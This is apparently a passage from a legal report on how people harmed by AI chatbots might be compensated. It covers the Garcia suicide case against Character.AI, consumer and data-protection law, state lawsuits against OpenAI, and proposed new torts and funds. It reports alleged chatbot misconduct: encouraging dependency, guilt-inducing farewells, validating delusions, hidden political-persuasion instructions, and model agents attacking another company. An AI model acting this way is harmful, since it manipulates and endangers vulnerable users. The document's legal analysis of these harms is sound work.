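American courts have no single definition of a product or list of the kinds of damage covered, so in *Garcia* a federal judge in Florida had to decide from earlier cases whether a companion app was a product. The case concerned Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. The app, Character.AI, has chatbots that play characters.

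At that stage, the judge had to accept the factual allegations in the complaint by Sewell's mother as true. According to the complaint, Sewell talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone, exchanged affectionate messages with the chatbot about coming "home" to it, and took his own life.

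His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* lists her claims, including strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, loss of a child's companionship, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case.

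The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), signed by Judge Anne Conway on 20 May, let nearly all of the lawsuit over Character.AI continue. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case alleging that it had distracted a driver, because the claim concerned the app's design and not any idea it expressed. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

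Garcia had complained about both content (the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide) and design. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the chatbots' human mannerisms, such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

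This reasoning helps claimants a great deal, perhaps too much. Every harmful conversation depends on some design choice, so a careful lawyer could recast almost any complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about its design. The distinction between words and design works well for age checks, which a court can assess without reading any messages. It works less well for mannerisms such as stuttering, which a chatbot produces by writing words such as "Uhm". A jury would have had to decide whether those mannerisms made the app dangerous or were simply part of how a fictional character spoke.

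Conway also let the negligence claim proceed. She held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, though she was not persuaded that the company had the kind of control over Sewell that a hospital has over a patient. Google remained in the case because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app and known of the dangers.

The distress claim failed for two reasons. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact before they call conduct outrageous, and everything had happened on Sewell's phone or other devices. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, not his mother, who was not present. The contact requirement would also defeat the companion user's claim in Florida, however severe the distress.

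The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI model decides which posts to remove from a platform.

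No higher court reviewed that point. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises the judge's analysis as cursory. FIRE, which campaigns for free expression, urged her to allow an immediate appeal. She refused in July 2025, partly because the case would continue even if the appeal succeeded, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

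On 7 January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the judge dismissed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that they had 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows that the settlement was still pending in late February while lawyers argued over fees.

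The Center for Humane Technology, which supported Garcia, took the ruling to show that AI systems can be products under the law. That is true only with the judge's qualification about ideas and expressions, and a trial court's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that such intermediate victories may give claimants false hope. The case also concerned a death, which every system of product liability treats as damage, so Conway did not have to decide whether Sewell could have claimed for his dependence on the app if he had lived and stayed well.

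### Manipulative design as a defect

Gordon-Tapiero argues in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* that companies design companion apps to maximise profit by encouraging engagement and dependency, which can lead to addiction. Such an app could have a design defect. A company that knows its app harms vulnerable users should at least warn them, and could be liable if it does not. Courts would develop the standards gradually, and companies would have a reason to make companions safer without withdrawing them.

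American courts have already accepted some claims of this type. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes a case about a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. Parents alleged that it encouraged young people to drive at over 100 miles an hour, and a federal appeals court let them sue over the app's negligent design. The feature was dangerous whatever users wrote in their messages. Similarly, a court could examine whether an app tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye without having to judge the rest of the conversation.

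A claimant might use the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues to show that a safer alternative exists, since the wellbeing app Flourish did not use manipulative farewells. A company would therefore find it hard to argue that a companion app needs them. A safer alternative to warmth or memory would be harder to identify, because these features may both relieve a user's loneliness and make the app difficult to give up.

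John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, objects that liability without fault may discourage AI systems that do more good than harm, and that courts cannot know enough to weigh all its consequences. His objection is reasonable against a rule that made companies pay for every injury. It is weaker against a design claim, because the claimant must still prove a defect, and in many states the court compares the design's risks with its benefits, which would include the comfort an AI companion gives to thousands of lonely people.

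Of the five users, the deluded user would benefit most from Gordon-Tapiero's proposal. The claim could focus on a chatbot's tendency to validate delusions, and the user would not have to prove what any manager knew. The sister would still face the restrictions on relatives' claims. The investor's claim would usually fail because American product liability, like the European directive, excludes pure economic loss. The voter has no injury that product liability recognises.

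The proposal seems to fit the companion user best, since it treats the encouragement of dependency as a defect. But unless a court accepted dependency itself as an injury, the user could prove that the app was defective and still recover nothing. The user might still benefit indirectly if the threat of claims by people who became ill led the company to remove its guilt-inducing farewells, since that would make the app easier for everyone to leave.

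## Statutory claims, public enforcement and proposed new torts

A legislature can allow compensation for harms that judges refuse to treat as damage, as the Scottish Parliament did for workers with pleural plaques. Some statutes already cover losses that negligence and product liability do not, but most of these statutes deal with what a business told its customers or did with their data, and several let only a public authority sue.

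### Consumer protection claims

Consumer statutes prohibit misleading and unfair business practices. The test is generally whether a practice was likely to mislead an ordinary customer, so the claimant does not have to show that anyone at the company intended to deceive. A false promise that an app is safe can break the law even if its author believed it. The table covers claims by individual users over misleading practices.

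| Place | Fault required | Financial loss | Distress or illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | None | Only the lost value of the product | No |
| Germany | Intent or carelessness | Yes | Not for distress alone |
| United Kingdom | None, but a careful trader may have a defence | Yes, if foreseeable | Yes for distress |
| Australia | None | Yes | Mostly no |

In the United States, only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Every state also has its own statute, and most let individuals sue, often only if they have lost money or property. Florida's statute is narrow. In *Rollins v Heller* (1984), burglars robbed a house whose alarm had failed, and a Florida court held that the owners could recover the lost value of the alarm system under the statute, but not the value of the stolen goods. Similarly, an investor misled by a chatbot in Florida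 might recover the subscription fee but not the lost savings. The deluded user could not claim for illness under the statute, because it excludes personal injury.

In Idaho, a buyer who has lost any money can claim actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater. Someone misled into paying $20 for a companion app could therefore receive $1,000, while someone who used the free version for six hours a day would receive nothing.

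Since 2022, European Union law has required member states to offer compensation to consumers harmed by unfair commercial practices, though each state sets the conditions. In Germany, consumers can recover their losses if a business intentionally or carelessly used an unfair practice that led them to a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. This covers pure economic loss, which section 823(1) of the Civil Code does not. If a platform's chatbot promoted turbine shares with a false profit figure, the German investor would no longer have to prove that the platform had contracted to supply information. A general assistant with no stake in the shares is a harder case, because its praise may not be a commercial practice.

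The European Commission's guidance treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving could therefore break the rules without selling anything. The German companion user would still need a financial loss to claim damages.

Since 2014, British consumers have had their own right to damages for misleading statements and aggressive practices that were a significant factor in their decision to make a contract or a payment. Parliament kept this right when it replaced the surrounding rules in 2025. Damages can include a sum for "alarm, distress or physical inconvenience". Aggressive practices include undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure a customer. If the companion user tried to cancel a subscription, the app replied that it would die alone, and the user then paid for another year, a court could award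 something for the distress without a diagnosis. This is the closest English law comes to compensating the companion user, but the claim would depend on the renewal rather than the loss of friends.

None of this helps the voter, since changing one's mind about nuclear power is not a decision to buy anything.

Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in trade even when the business took care. In *Google v ACCC* (2013), the High Court of Australia held that Google was not responsible for misleading advertisements beside its search results, because users would understand that it was only passing on the advertisers' messages. A chatbot company would find that argument harder to make, since its own model composes the answers. The investor could recover the £40,000, less a deduction for the investor's own carelessness.

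The deluded user would do worse than the investor under this part of Australian consumer law, because in 2004 the Australian Parliament barred most claims for personal injury caused by misleading conduct. It did so to stop claimants from using consumer law to avoid new limits on injury awards. Negligence law, by contrast, favours the deluded user. A claimant with both personal injury and financial loss may therefore need to bring both kinds of claim.

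### Compensation under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives victims a right to damages, unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Article 82 covers both material and non-material damage, so claimants do not have to show financial loss or illness.

The leading case, *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), began when Austria's postal company used people's social and demographic characteristics to estimate which political parties they would favour. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. It did not share this with anyone else, but he was upset and felt exposed, and he claimed €1,000. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove damage and a causal link as well as a breach of the GDPR. But it rejected an Austrian rule that the damage must reach a certain level of seriousness.

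National courts decide how much to award, and the sums can be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that Facebook users had suffered damage merely by losing control of data that outsiders had copied from the site. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate.

The voter could claim under the GDPR only if the company had handled personal data unlawfully, and a manipulative message does not in itself breach the regulation. If the company gave its chatbot the same hidden instruction to oppose nuclear power in every conversation, the voter would struggle to identify a breach. The voter would have a better claim if the company had inferred their politics from chats about bills and holidays and used that inference to choose its arguments. The GDPR gives special protection to data about political opinions, and the company would normally need explicit consent to use it in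 this way. But the voter could claim only for harm caused by the misuse of data, such as distress at the profiling, and not for the change in their opinion about nuclear power.

The GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly, and the companion user might argue that an app breaches this requirement when it uses data about someone's loneliness to time messages urging them to stay. But the GDPR's drafters wrote a data protection statute, and a court that took this argument very far would turn it into a general law against manipulation.

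Regulators can act even if no one brings a claim. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly for processing users' data without a valid legal basis. The fine did not compensate users.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was written for this kind of product. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes customer service bots. The operator must:

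- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a published procedure for responding to suicidal messages, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

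Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The phrase comes from the rules on who may bring a lawsuit and probably covers more than illness or lost money, although the California courts have yet to settle its meaning here. The right belongs to any injured "person", not only to users, so a parent or the sister could argue that it includes them.

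The minimum award depends on how violations are counted. Suppose a 15-year-old uses an app for six hours a day for 100 days, and the app omits one required reminder each day. The minimum is $100,000 if each omission is a violation, but $1,000 if the whole failure is a single violation.

SB 243 would do little for the five users. The companion user is an adult who knows the chatbot is an AI, so the operator does not have to remind this user to take breaks. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but the legislature removed that provision. The law does not address delusions, investments or politics. The deluded user might have a claim if the illness led to suicidal messages and the app had no procedure for answering them.

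Other states have done less to provide compensation. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for handling suicidal messages, and it requires reminders for adults as well as children. But only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go to a suicide prevention fund. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots likewise relies on public enforcement. In Maine, failing to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot is an unfair trade practice, so a customer must generally have lost money or property to sue.

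### State lawsuits against OpenAI

At least 11 American states have sued OpenAI, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. Florida announced that it was seeking damages for Floridians and an end to the practices it described (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

The Florida Attorney General's complaint contains ten claims. Four allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under Florida's consumer statute. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which concerns harm to the community as a whole. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains that Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to restrict its collection of children's data.

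Some of Florida's allegations resemble the companion user's experience. The state objects to features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" and to a chatbot that falsely presents itself as having emotions to win trust. It argues that these practices are unfair under a three-part test, which requires that they cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A court could find the test satisfied without deciding whether any particular user was ill.

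On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that the alleged harms include poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that four of the attorneys general announced their cases together under their states' consumer fraud acts. Arizona mainly accuses OpenAI of deception, according to its Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, but it also challenges ChatGPT's design. It argues that simulated compassion leads vulnerable people to trust the chatbot's advice too much, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The eight states want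 financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

Texas has also sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws, alleging harmful advice and addiction among children, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. The California Attorney General's Office announced its own case in November in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead concerns OpenAI's testing of experimental models, whose agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and the case offers nothing to a manipulated user.

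OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers launched in August, and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all predate that version, though the states doubt that it is any safer. Past conduct can still justify penalties, but OpenAI could argue that a court no longer needs to order changes the company has already made.

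None of these cases has produced a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law. Florida's case stalled over whether it belonged in state or federal court. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, arguing that one claim depends on a federal children's privacy statute, and Florida asked the judge to send it back. Seven weeks later the judge had still not decided, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

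### Who receives the money

Florida can seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer statute. A violation counts as wilful even if the company did not know, but should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Any penalties would go to the state's general funds, and the law would not require Florida to give any of the money to the people whom ChatGPT had misled.

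A court can also order a company to pay for reducing a public nuisance. Tom's Hardware reports that New Mexico won a $567 million order of this kind against Meta in August 2026, in addition to a $375 million penalty. Such spending may benefit a whole community, for example through treatment or education, but it does not compensate individuals for their losses.

Florida's requests for damages and restitution are more promising for individual users, but restitution usually means returning what customers paid. A user who paid $20 a month for a year might get back $240, whatever else they lost. To obtain more for people who became ill, the state would have to deal with the same differences in medical history and causation that complicate private claims. An injunction protects future users but does not compensate anyone for past losses.

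Public cases can still help private claimants indirectly. A state can afford to pursue internal emails and test results that no single investor could, and a document showing that managers knowingly kept a harmful feature would be valuable in a later claim. Users who waited for a public case to produce such evidence would have to watch the deadlines for their own claims.

A claimant with a valid private claim can recover only what the defendant is able to pay. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle the *Garcia* case. In early December it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

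Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company. Lenders with security over its assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts. People with injury claims usually share what remains with other unsecured creditors. If $20 million of a $32 million sale went to those ahead of them, and unsecured claims totaled $60 million, each unsecured creditor would receive 20 cents for every dollar owed, so a user with a $500,000 claim would get $100,000. These figures are invented, apart from the approximate sale price. Insurance or a solvent co-defendant could increase what the user recovers. But a buyer in such a sale usually takes the business free of most old claims, so the app may continue while its former users go largely unpaid.

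The sale also includes users' chats. Character.AI says its users' data will move to the buyer, except for data from under-18s. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' conversations, for good privacy reasons. Claimants need those conversations as evidence, and may have to ask a court to ensure they are preserved.

### Fixed sums for manipulation

Lawmakers could let every manipulated user claim a fixed sum without proving loss. Illinois has tried this with biometric data, through a 2008 statute that lets people claim $1,000 for each careless violation, such as collecting fingerprints without written consent, and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

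A similar law for chatbots could entitle users to $1,000 if their chatbot had secret instructions to change their political opinions, or kept pressing them to stay after they asked it to stop. The voter and the companion user would both have a claim, at least in state courts, and nobody would have to put a dollar value on a friendship or an opinion. The investor would gain little, because $1,000 is a small fraction of the lost savings.

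The problem is that total damages bear no relation to the harm. In *Cothron v White Castle* (2023), the Illinois court treated every scan of a worker's fingerprint as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The following year, the state legislature limited each worker to one recovery. Even with one recovery per person, a hidden political instruction affecting a million users would cost $1 billion at $1,000 each, although the field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that it might have changed few minds. Capping the total and prohibiting only a short list of practices would make the proposal much more reasonable, and probably the most practical way to compensate the voter and the companion user.

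### A duty of loyalty

The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed that companies owe a duty of loyalty to people who trust them with their data. The duty would bar a company from using the data, or designing its product, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Solicitors and trustees already owe comparable duties.

This would help an investor whose platform earned a commission on turbine shares. In *Nocton v Lord Ashburton* (1914), a solicitor advised a client to give up part of the security for a loan, which benefited the solicitor. The House of Lords held that the client could recover his loss without proving fraud. The investor could similarly claim the £40,000 without proving that anyone had lied.

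Courts can also make a disloyal adviser hand over the profit, even if the client has lost nothing. This avoids having to measure the companion user's loss, but the award might be very small. A user who paid £10 a month for a year would bring in £120 of revenue, apart from any advertising. The deluded user could use the duty to support a claim over a company's choice to keep a profitable but harmful feature. The voter might also be able to prove disloyalty, but there may be no profit to recover.

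The American legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company whose income depends on users' attention cannot be loyal to those users while its directors serve its shareholders. But the proposal is partly meant to make some companies change how they earn money. The harder problem is deciding what a user's best interests are. It is much easier for a judge to recognise an undisclosed commission than to decide whether a user spent an evening badly, so the duty would work better for the investor than for the companion user.

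### A tort protecting mental autonomy

Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who write about law and neuroscience, have argued for a right to mental self-determination and for criminalising some severe interferences with it. A civil claim based on the same right could make a company liable for deliberately and secretly bypassing a person's judgement.

The voter would benefit most, because the tort would treat the interference itself as the injury. The companion user might also succeed if the company had designed its farewells to make leaving difficult. Neither would have to show financial loss. Judges could award a conventional sum, as they did for the lost choice in *Rees*, and add compensation for any illness or expense. The investor and the deluded user would gain another claim but would still have to prove what the manipulation had caused. The sister would gain nothing, because nobody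 had manipulated her.

A judge-made tort would be unfair to companies, in addition to raising problems of definition and free speech, because it would apply to conduct they had already finished. A developer could learn that its AI's friendly tone was unlawful only by losing a case, whereas a statute can name the forbidden practices in advance. If courts did create the tort, they could reduce this unfairness by starting with secret instructions, which a company can hardly issue by accident.

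### Compensation funds and compulsory insurance

A fund would pay injured users without requiring them to win a lawsuit. New Zealand has had a public scheme for accidental injuries since 1974. It pays regardless of fault, and in return people cannot sue for compensation for the injuries it covers. It covers mental injury only in limited circumstances, such as after a physical injury, certain sexual crimes or a traumatic event at work, so it would normally not cover the deluded user.

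A fund designed for chatbots could cover psychiatric illness and be financed by a levy on companies. A levy of 10p a month for each of 30 million users would raise £36 million a year, enough for 1,200 awards of £30,000. The deluded user would be the main beneficiary, and the sister could also qualify if the rules covered relatives. Either could be paid even if the company went bankrupt. The fund could set awards on a fixed scale based on how severe an illness was and how long it lasted. Including the investor would be unwise, because people could then speculate at other users' expense.

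Someone would still have to decide which illnesses chatbots had caused. In the earlier hypothetical, 30 users became ill but only 10 would have stayed well without the chatbot. Paying all 30 would triple the cost, while asking each user to prove that the chatbot caused their illness would bring back the main difficulty of a lawsuit. Britain's scheme for people severely disabled by vaccines has rejected most of its claims, largely because its assessors were not persuaded that the vaccine was responsible. A flat levy would also charge a careful company as much per user as a reckless one.

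Compulsory insurance would deal with that last problem, because insurers could charge more for riskier products. British drivers must already insure against injuring others, and the industry runs a body that pays the victims of uninsured drivers. A similar requirement would have made Character.AI's claimants less dependent on the price of its platform. But insurers pay only when the insured company is legally liable, so the companion user and the voter would need a new right before insurance could help them.
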